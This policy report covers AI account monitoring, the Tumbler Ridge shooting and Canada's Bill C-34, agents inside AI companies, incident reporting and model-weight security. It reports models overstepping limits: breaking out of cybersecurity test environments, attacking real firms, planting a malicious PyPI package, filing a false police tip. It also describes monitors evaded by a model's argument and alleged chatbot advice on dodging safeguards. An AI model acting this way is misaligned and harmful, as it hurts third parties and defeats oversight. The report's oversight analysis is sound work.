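Account monitoring covers what a customer does over days or months and what different accounts have in common, while a classifier is applied to one exchange at a time. Monitoring is slower and mostly detects misuse after it has happened. Someone at the company then has to decide whether to close an account, alert other companies or call the police.

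### What shows up only across sessions

Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic disrupted several operations that would have been hard to recognise from a single conversation (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026).

The simplest pattern in an account's history is a user retrying a refused request. A user linked to China's security services asked Claude for a report on suppressing dissent, and Claude refused. The user reworded the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target. The second request looks much worse to someone who has seen the first.

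Investigators also link accounts, for example through shared servers or VPN connections. Anthropic banned 16 accounts run by two units associated with Iranian security agencies. The units were separately building tools for the same surveillance database.

Automated use shows in the volume of messages. A Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, these personas sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly two per second, and talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception or the money-making.

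A harmful project can also come together gradually. One user was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers through a third country to get around European trade controls. Most of the requests were for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, which many purchasing clerks also ask for in legitimate work.

### From a flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles possible violence:

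1. Automated systems, including classifiers and lists of blocked terms, flag a conversation or an account.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material in context, including the surrounding conversation and earlier behaviour, and can dismiss it, find a violation or escalate it.
3. If the user has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI closes the account, may close the same person's other accounts, and tries to stop them opening new ones. The user can appeal to OpenAI.
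4. A small number of cases get a deeper investigation, which rates the risk against structured criteria.
5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

OpenAI does not describe formally warning users before banning them. A warning might deter a careless user, but it would also reveal to a determined attacker what the company had noticed.

Anthropic has a team that investigates organised misuse and also takes tips from outside partners. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the investigators try to identify who is behind an operation, ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the classifiers, and share the findings with governments and other companies when relevant. In the dating case, Anthropic passed details to the other AI companies whose models the studio was using, and to Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps.

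### How late the companies were

In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application was for a military institute to alter a virus so that it would spread more easily and evade immunity. The institute's involvement in such research worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, and it found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, or say how long the platform had been running.

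Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and other AI developers. The operator returned within days and, within weeks, was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform further, and had changed it to send biology questions to models that refused less. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

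In another case, a single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build Mali's intelligence service a surveillance platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic closed the account after the platform was built, but this had no effect on the platform because it runs on the service's own machines with local models.

These reports are the best public evidence on account monitoring, and they include failures. Anthropic admits that in one surveillance case Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. But the companies choose which cases to publish, and nobody outside knows how much misuse they miss. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, so this larger sample can't give a detection rate either.

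### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school and one was an educational assistant there. About 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its automated systems had flagged conversations describing scenarios of gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian public-interest law clinic. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that human reviewers had then considered telling the police, but decided against it because they saw no "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

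Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public, even though it had a system for recognising banned users who return. The company then contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). According to the province, as reported by SeekYourSounds, OpenAI staff had met provincial officials the day after the shooting without mentioning the account, and asked for an RCMP contact a day later. If OpenAI had to ask for a contact, it had no working route for an urgent warning.

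O'Leary promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic reviews of the thresholds for automatic flags. She also described looser criteria for referral, under which a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time before OpenAI will consider the danger imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. She wrote that under these criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

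OpenAI had begun revising the criteria several months before O'Leary's letter, which raises the question of whether it could have caught the case in time. O'Leary does not say whether the company re-examined accounts it had banned under the old criteria. Rechecking recent bans for violence whenever the threshold changes would be a precaution that takes little work, since reviewers have already identified those accounts. No one can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for not alerting the police, and the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported.

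In September the magazine Mother Jones alleged that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The article does not describe its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026). MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026) adds the claim that the chatbot gave tips on avoiding another ban. If the allegations are true, the failure was in the model's answers as well as in the decision on referral.

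### How many people should a company report?

Lowering the threshold for reporting users also leads to more mistaken reports. Suppose a service has 500 million users, and 50 of them will discuss a killing with the chatbot and then attempt it within a year. If the company reports 40 of those 50 and wrongly reports one in every 100,000 of the other users, the police would get 40 correct reports and about 5,000 mistaken ones. Fewer than one report in a hundred would concern a real attacker.

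A mistaken report can do harm. One reason OpenAI gave for avoiding excessive referrals is that it can be distressing to have police turn up at your home. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, said a duty to report every suspicion is "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

Police can check a report against their records without visiting the person. They may already have a file on the person or know that there are guns in the house, which may change how they interpret a conversation that a company's reviewer found ambiguous. This is an argument for a middle level of referral, in which a specialised police unit receives less certain cases and checks them against its records before deciding whether to act. The unit would need strict rules on deleting reports that lead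 to no further action.

### Canada's bill

Canada's government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. If a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, a chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge.

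Bill C-34 would not require companies to report such a user to the police. According to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance*, they would not have to search proactively for harmful content either. Companies would instead publish safety plans with their risk assessments and statistics. A new Digital Safety Commission could issue guidance on when services should contact law enforcement, according to GALA, and impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

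These rules probably would not have changed much in this case. The duty to interrupt depends on the user expressing an intention, and someone who presents a plan as fiction may never do so. A crisis line could help a person who is willing to talk, but the police would still not have heard about the account.

The bill was before a House of Commons committee in early December, where the responsible minister, Marc Miller, cited Tumbler Ridge to defend it, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill leaves dozens of key issues to later regulations, as Geist points out in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026), so the chatbot duties may be years away even if it passes soon. British Columbia has separately asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks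 Criminal Code change* (2026).

### Users whom the provider can't see

Some business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps none of their data. Classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, but analysts have no history to review later. The virologists' platform used a service with no data retention to hide its content, and its users kept using Claude this way after the bans. Anthropic concluded that safeguards for dangerous biology need both checks on who the user is and at least basic data retention.

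Resellers also make monitoring harder, because many customers can share one account. One account that Anthropic investigated relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them drafted a complete grant application for poxvirus research in about an hour. Unless the provider can tell the customers apart, they look like one very busy user with scattered interests. The same problem arises when people use a model through a cloud platform or another company's product, because the developer may know only the company.

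Stolen access keys make an attacker look like a legitimate customer. A French-speaking hacker who attacked European political parties and media in spring 2026 used only stolen keys for a month. The hacker's traffic was mixed with that of the keys' real owners, so banning an account would have punished the customer whose key was stolen.

Banned users can also move to other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently meant for other companies' models. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user had asked for edits to status reports on other covert operations, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT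 Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), so OpenAI learned about those operations when they were already running.

Sharing information between companies helps here if the next provider takes part, but it has no effect on a model the user has downloaded.

### Privacy and identity checks

People tell chatbots things they would never post in public, so monitoring chatbot conversations is more intrusive than monitoring a social network. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes many users' anger when OpenAI disclosed that it scans conversations and may pass threats to the police. Someone who fears a police visit may stop asking about their violent thoughts, and then neither the chatbot nor a crisis line can help.

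Legal penalties could make this worse. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* (The Epoch Times) argues that companies facing unclear duties and large fines have every incentive to err on the side of caution. A company may be fined heavily for missing a report but risks little by making a mistaken one. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) acknowledges that the bill engages the rights to free expression and to protection from unreasonable searches.

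The companies reply that people read only a small part of the traffic. OpenAI's reviewers see flagged conversations through secure systems and under confidentiality rules. OpenAI's policy on government requests (2026) is to hand over user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. These limits are sensible, but users have to trust that the company keeps to them.

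Privacy-preserving analysis can reduce how much people need to read. In Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, a model summarises conversations without identifying details, and software groups similar summaries so that analysts see patterns instead of individual chats. This can help find a network of accounts that all send nearly the same prompt, but it is a poor way to find one teenager planning an attack, because a rare conversation doesn't form a group. For such cases a provider could keep records only of flagged exchanges and delete the rest quickly, but it would then lose the innocent-looking early steps of a longer project.

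Checking every user's identity would make it easier to recognise banned people who return, as Van Rootselaar did. But people could no longer ask anonymously about an abusive partner or an illness, and hackers could steal the stored identity documents. Professional criminals would often get through anyway. One group in Anthropic's report used automation to get past identity checks on other services. It also tricked victims into completing real checks, then took over the verified sessions.

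Deleting identity documents after a check, as Bill C-34 would require for age checks, protects users but leaves the provider with nothing to compare a new account against. Checking only the few accounts that resemble a banned one or show signs of resale would intrude on far fewer people than checking everyone at sign-up.

### Who supervises the monitoring

No public body in the United States, the EU or the UK is specifically responsible for supervising how AI companies monitor accounts and decide whether to report users to authorities, though several are responsible for part of this.

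In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises, but that power doesn't cover whether the company should have called the police. In the EU, national data protection authorities oversee how companies handle personal data, while the AI Office can question developers about their safeguards. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act also requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. This duty applies less clearly to private conversations with a chatbot than to social networks. Britain's data protection regulator has a similar role to its EU counterparts. The Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, gave the communications regulator Ofcom powers over only some chatbots. UK AISI tests safeguards but doesn't regulate companies.

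In February, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information about its policies and its applications' exchanges with Van Rootselaar. The commissioner opened an investigation in June when the company had not complied, and in September ordered it to produce the material. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, as The Canadian Press reported in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation concerns the use of personal information and whether ChatGPT's responses could have influenced behaviour. Several victims and their families are also suing OpenAI, and their cases may reveal more about the decision not to call the police.

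## Models at work inside companies, and the reporting of incidents

Before most release checks apply, a new model may already have been in use inside its developer for weeks, acting on networks and often running with fewer safeguards than the public version. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned that companies would first use their most advanced AI systems internally.

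Until recently, outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late for some of the most severe risks. By then, a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) could have started unauthorised copies of itself or tampered with the training of its successor.

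Most legal duties also apply only after development. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) counts internal systems among the least governed uses of AI. The EU's AI Act imposes some duties during development, but it largely doesn't cover tools that a company never intends to sell.

### How much of the work agents do

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) collects the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. The company estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development that month, up from under 1% in February. Leading means that agents do most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise, correct and approve. In November, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked 5.7 workdays for every workday a human researcher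 worked.

These figures measure volume, and nobody knows how closely volume tracks research progress. Quality has also risen on at least some tasks. According to *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026), when Claude was asked to speed up the code for training a small model, it made the code 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research call this process "handoff" and divide it into doing the work, reviewing it and making decisions. Agents already do most of the work and much of the reviewing. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to start a costly training run or release a model.

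Competition pushes companies to hand over those decisions as well. Suppose agents do 90% of a project ten times as fast as people could, while people do the remaining 10% at the old speed. The project then takes

0.10 + (0.90 ÷ 10) = 0.19

of the original time, and the human part accounts for more than half of that. However fast the agents become, the project can't take less than 10% of the original time while people keep their share. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input.

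### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape a sealed test environment and enter Hugging Face's working systems. Anthropic then searched its own records and found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August.

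All four incidents happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs it recognised that the company was real and carried on.
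- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security firm, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the firm's systems.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
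- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

The isolation of the test environment failed. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so few other protections were in place. Nobody had checked every route to the internet beforehand or watched these runs live. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

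Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it revised that view, concluding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original session and edited its input. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. When they reran the model that had stopped, it usually continued, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

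In a simulated copy of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed a problem this severe.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what changed. The company paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It built a classifier that detects an attempt to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now follow new rules:

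- Tests have no internet access by default, and the tester confirms this before each one.
- The tester checks that the task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for a way around it.
- The prompt tells the model what it must not do ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment ("You do not have internet access").
- A monitor follows each run live and ends it if the model goes beyond its permitted targets.

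The evaluation organisation METR is also investigating, with access to the transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information with it.

### Government websites, a police tip and other companies

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a different group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It had also used link-shortening services to get past limits in its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and described the impact as minimal.

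In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam. Filling in a form takes little capability, so even a small model like Haiku, which would fall below any capability threshold, can do it.

Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. This blunt remedy makes tests of browsing agents less realistic, but it is the right default until the company can reliably stop an agent from submitting a real form.

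Meta and Google have had similar cases. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Four developers have had such incidents, so the way the industry runs these tests looks like part of the problem.

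| Anthropic case | What let it happen | Time to detection | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Open internet connection | About seven months | 9 September |
| Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and research model, from April | Open internet connection | About three months for the earliest | 30 July |
| Haiku 4.5's police tip, July | Nothing blocked a real form | About two months, including the report to police | October |

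The Philadelphia police called their wait "unacceptable". In the July review, however, most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the break-ins. The company notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations three days after identifying the break-ins, and it went public three days after that. Better monitoring could have shortened the delay by months, compared with the days that a reporting deadline starting at discovery would have saved.

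### How companies watch their own agents

Anthropic's AI monitors read transcripts of its agents' work after the fact and flag one or two in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. Further automated filtering and summaries reduce these to about 50 that people read. From these figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, so people read about one in every one to two million. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions went on to further review.

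A low share is not alarming in itself, because most transcripts are routine. The number of serious cases that never reach a reviewer matters more, and the companies have published little about that. Anthropic says that it did not extensively evaluate its summaries and human review. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work.

The steps can lose a lot between them. Suppose monitors cover 95% of sessions and flag 90% of the serious problems in them, and reviewers recognise 80% of what reaches them. The share caught is

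0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.684,

so about 32% of serious problems get through. Three independent filters that could each block an attack would do far better, but here every step has to work. A monitor that can stop an agent without waiting for a person avoids this weakness.

Anthropic's tests on its own incidents support blocking actions live. Its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour, while monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Anthropic also found that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks, which left those tasks in use for longer.

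Monitoring also has gaps. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Anthropic has acknowledged that there are simple ways to turn its monitoring off. After the July incidents, Anthropic extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of frontier agents.

An agent may keep running even after its behaviour is quickly flagged. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the company's monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Reviewers may need more authority, or better tools, to stop a run as soon as they see a problem.

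A large incident could overwhelm the reviewers, who would need 100 weeks to read 5,000 serious flags at 50 transcripts a week. A company would add people in an emergency, and Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in the year. But reassigning staff takes days, and the agents could keep working during that time.

In December, UK AISI reported that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. This makes it more important to isolate agents and limit what they can do, since neither measure depends on whether the model accurately reveals its reasoning.

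### The reporting system for the US government

Emil Michael is building a reporting system for the SI Force that should give the government early warning of such incidents. Stan reports that the system should cover breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, and that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. In mid-October the SI Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrective action.

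No new rule backs the warning. The task force discussed no new laws or regulations at its first official meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites. Companies still have good reason to cooperate, since the administration took two Anthropic models offline in June. But fear of a similar order could also make a company slower to report incidents, or less eager to search old records for ones that nobody else has noticed. Anthropic's search found four break-ins and brought the company a lot of bad publicity.

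Aviation regulators have dealt with the same problem by giving some protection to people who promptly report their own mistakes. The SI Force could offer developers similar protection, as long as it did not cover concealment or a failure to fix the cause. The SI Force would also need to require developers to update their reports. Anthropic's diagnosis changed substantially within six weeks, and an official who had read only the first report would have blamed a configuration error.

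State and EU reporting deadlines apply mainly to incidents serious enough to meet a legal definition. The new channel would add the most if it also accepted reports of near misses, such as an agent that switched off its monitoring but did no damage.

### Measuring the handoff

Incident reports tell officials what has already gone wrong. Pistillo and colleagues want CAISI to set a standard for regular reports on how much authority a company has given its agents. Companies would send the reports to the government, publish them, or both, and independent assessors would check them. The main measures would be:

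| Question | Proposed measure |
|---|---|
| Does review catch problems? | Share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both monitors and people |
| How fast do people respond? | Time from an agent's action to a flag, a human review and a fix |
| How freely do agents choose research? | Level of automation for each kind of task, and computing power agents can allocate themselves |
| Who makes the big decisions? | List of decisions reserved for people, and any cases where an agent made one |
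| Do people exercise judgment? | Share of deliberately flawed proposals from agents that people reject |

Other industries already plant flaws to test their staff. American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray displays to see how often screeners notice them. The method probably overstates how well reviewers perform, because people and models behave differently when they suspect a test, so a poor result would be more informative than a good one.

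The measure of human judgment is the most useful on the list. A company can truthfully report that a person approves every training run even if that person accepts whatever the agents propose. Testing the reviewer with planted proposals would reveal this. Apollo Research offers a monitoring product and evaluates models for developers, so it would gain from such a standard. But a government could run these tests without buying anything from Apollo.

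Apollo also wants evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a trial at OpenAI in November, with six Apollo staff spending four months examining training, tests and internal use. They would look for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. Apollo secured the right to explain publicly what limits it faced.

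Apollo has already used that right. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo had said OpenAI narrowed the trial, which might leave it unable to reach a conclusion. This is a weakness of voluntary access, although the public did learn about the limits while the trial was still running. The SAFE AI Act would address this weakness by giving government evaluators a legal right to work inside companies.

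### An early warning scheme modelled on bank regulation

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked banks one at a time and missed risks building up across all of them. Mehta sees the same gap in AI oversight and proposes a two-layer scheme for models that companies use internally.

In the first layer, a company's testers, outside researchers or government evaluators would report dangerous abilities, signs of lost control, security breaches and alignment failures to a government coordinator. In the United States, the Commerce Department's export control bureau could receive the reports and CAISI could assess them. The coordinator would pass each report to specialists with a prepared response, such as isolating a network or withdrawing access.

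Events in July make a good case for this layer. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's public disclosure and found break-ins that had gone unnoticed since April. The warning worked because OpenAI chose to publish it and Anthropic chose to act on it. A coordinator could have alerted every developer at once and asked each to check.

The second layer adjusts safeguards to risk, much as banks must hold more capital against riskier loans. It uses three scores, one of which estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

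ECAR = C × A × R

ECAR stands for "effective compute-at-risk". C is the computing power used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of users and systems it could affect. A and R range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems in the industry. A model with a high score would need stricter isolation, more independent testing or a slower rollout.

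Another score counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the tester's independence and access. Mehta's illustrative weights for access are 1.0 for full access to the model's internals and 0.2 for ordinary use through a programming interface, so a thousand hours by a fully independent tester with only ordinary access would count as 200. The third score measures how consistently a model behaves safely under attack and in unfamiliar situations.

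The damage score has two weak points. The first is that a sealed test environment brings R close to zero, but Anthropic's models were supposedly sealed off when they reached the internet. Mehta anticipates part of this problem and sets a minimum value of R for highly capable models, which would have to be fairly high to reflect this summer's incidents. The second is that A and R are relative to the industry's leaders. If every company doubled its agents' autonomy at the same time, A would stay the same, even though the scheme should detect such a shared increase. An absolute measure, such as how long agents work without human approval, would help.

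Mehta proposes starting with a voluntary trial, since neither the export control bureau nor CAISI has the authority to require such reports. The routing layer could come first because it needs only contacts, a common form and agreed response plans, while the scores need years of calibration.

### The request to pause cryptography research

In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, dated 5 December, announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people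 develop new attacks.

Checks at release can't deal with this kind of danger. Even if a company keeps a model on its own servers indefinitely, a method the model finds for breaking encryption may fit in a short document, and anyone who obtains it no longer needs the model. The NSA therefore tried to influence what the models work on. Executive Order 14409 provides for testing a model's abilities but doesn't address which research a developer may give it.

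A reasonable argument for a short pause is that replacing a widely used encryption method can take years, and an early leak would expose everyone who still relied on the old one. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If a foreign laboratory found the same weakness during a pause, defenders would have lost time.

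The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It protects American systems and breaks foreign codes, so it may want to keep secret a weakness that the public would want fixed. NIST, which sets the US government's encryption standards, would be a better choice to lead decisions on when to tell users about a weakness. The NSA could advise on how soon an adversary might find it.

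## Protecting model weights from theft

Anyone who obtains a model's stolen weights can use the model for anything it can do, for as long as they like, whereas a leaked discovery gives them only one method that the model found.

### Why theft defeats the other controls

A developer's classifiers, identity checks and account monitoring run on servers it controls, so a thief who runs a stolen copy of the model elsewhere avoids them all. The copy is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can remove that training by retraining the model. Withholding a model from release also does not prevent a thief from using it.

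In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND found that someone who has stolen a model's weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure that the weights fit into, and hardware to run the model. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimated that using a stolen model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

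UK AISI switched off GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards for its Zero Energy test, as a thief would, so the results give some idea of what a stolen copy could do.

RAND counted one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the best models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited leaks at Meta in 2023 and at the French company Mistral in 2024.

### RAND's five security levels

The scale that companies and officials now use to discuss weight security also comes from RAND's report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security staff and people at leading AI companies. The researchers listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and staging armed break-ins. They sorted attackers into five groups by skill and resources, and described what it would take to stop each group.

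| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access controls, software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, logs of sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
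| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Extra effort in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, because a thief who can't break the software may still be able to bribe a technician.

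RAND offered the levels as rough benchmarks, not a certification scheme. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. A company's claim to have reached SL4 or SL5 would therefore be harder to judge than a claim to have reached SL2.

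### How the defences work

The simplest defence is to give fewer people access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A restricted interface makes it easier to limit access, because researchers can run the model and study its answers without being able to copy the weights.

Two-person approval prevents anyone from moving weights alone. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, suggests enforcing it cryptographically, for example by splitting a secret between two people so that neither part works alone. Suppose that two of 50 authorised employees are spies for a foreign intelligence service. If one approval were enough, either could steal the weights. If the system chose two approvers at random, the chance of picking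 both spies would be 1 in 1,225. This protection disappears if people approve their colleagues' requests without reading them.

Encryption is hardest to maintain while the model is running, because a chip has to decrypt the weights to calculate with them. Confidential computing does both inside a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the machine can't read. Before the chip receives sensitive data, it proves cryptographically that it is genuine and running approved software. An intruder who takes over the server still can't read the weights.

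RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this method in 2024 but did not consider it ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still see gaps, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of the protection and chip makers' security models leave out physical attacks.

Operators can also restrict machines that hold weights to running only programs on an approved list. Under the draft SL5 standard, staff would have to test and cryptographically sign all code before loading it, and nobody could write and run code directly on these machines. This would block most malware. A thief might still combine several approved operations to leak data, and current chips have no mechanism to prevent this.

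Insider screening aims to identify employees who might help a thief. The draft standard has five levels of vetting, from basic checks to interviews with employees and their references. It also calls for closer monitoring of people with more access. The draft describes this as the closest a private company can get to a government security clearance.

Physical security includes guards, pairs of interlocking doors that stop an intruder from following an employee inside, and searches for hidden devices. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a machine. Physical security also includes shielding, because computers give off faint electromagnetic signals that can reveal what they are processing.

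### Limiting how fast data can leave

Weights take up a lot of storage, so a company can slow down a theft by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold them. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8,000 billion bits. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying it takes

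8,000 billion ÷ 10 billion = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. If the hardware lets out only 100 gigabytes a day, it takes

1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 days.

Ten days gives defenders time to notice a theft only if someone is watching. Anthropic took about three months to discover some of the break-ins by its own models this year. To make an unnoticed theft take a year, the company would have to lower the limit to about 2.7 gigabytes a day. Checking the traffic can also slow a theft. If a thief could hide stolen data in only 1% of the permitted 100 gigabytes a day, copying the weights would take 1,000 days.

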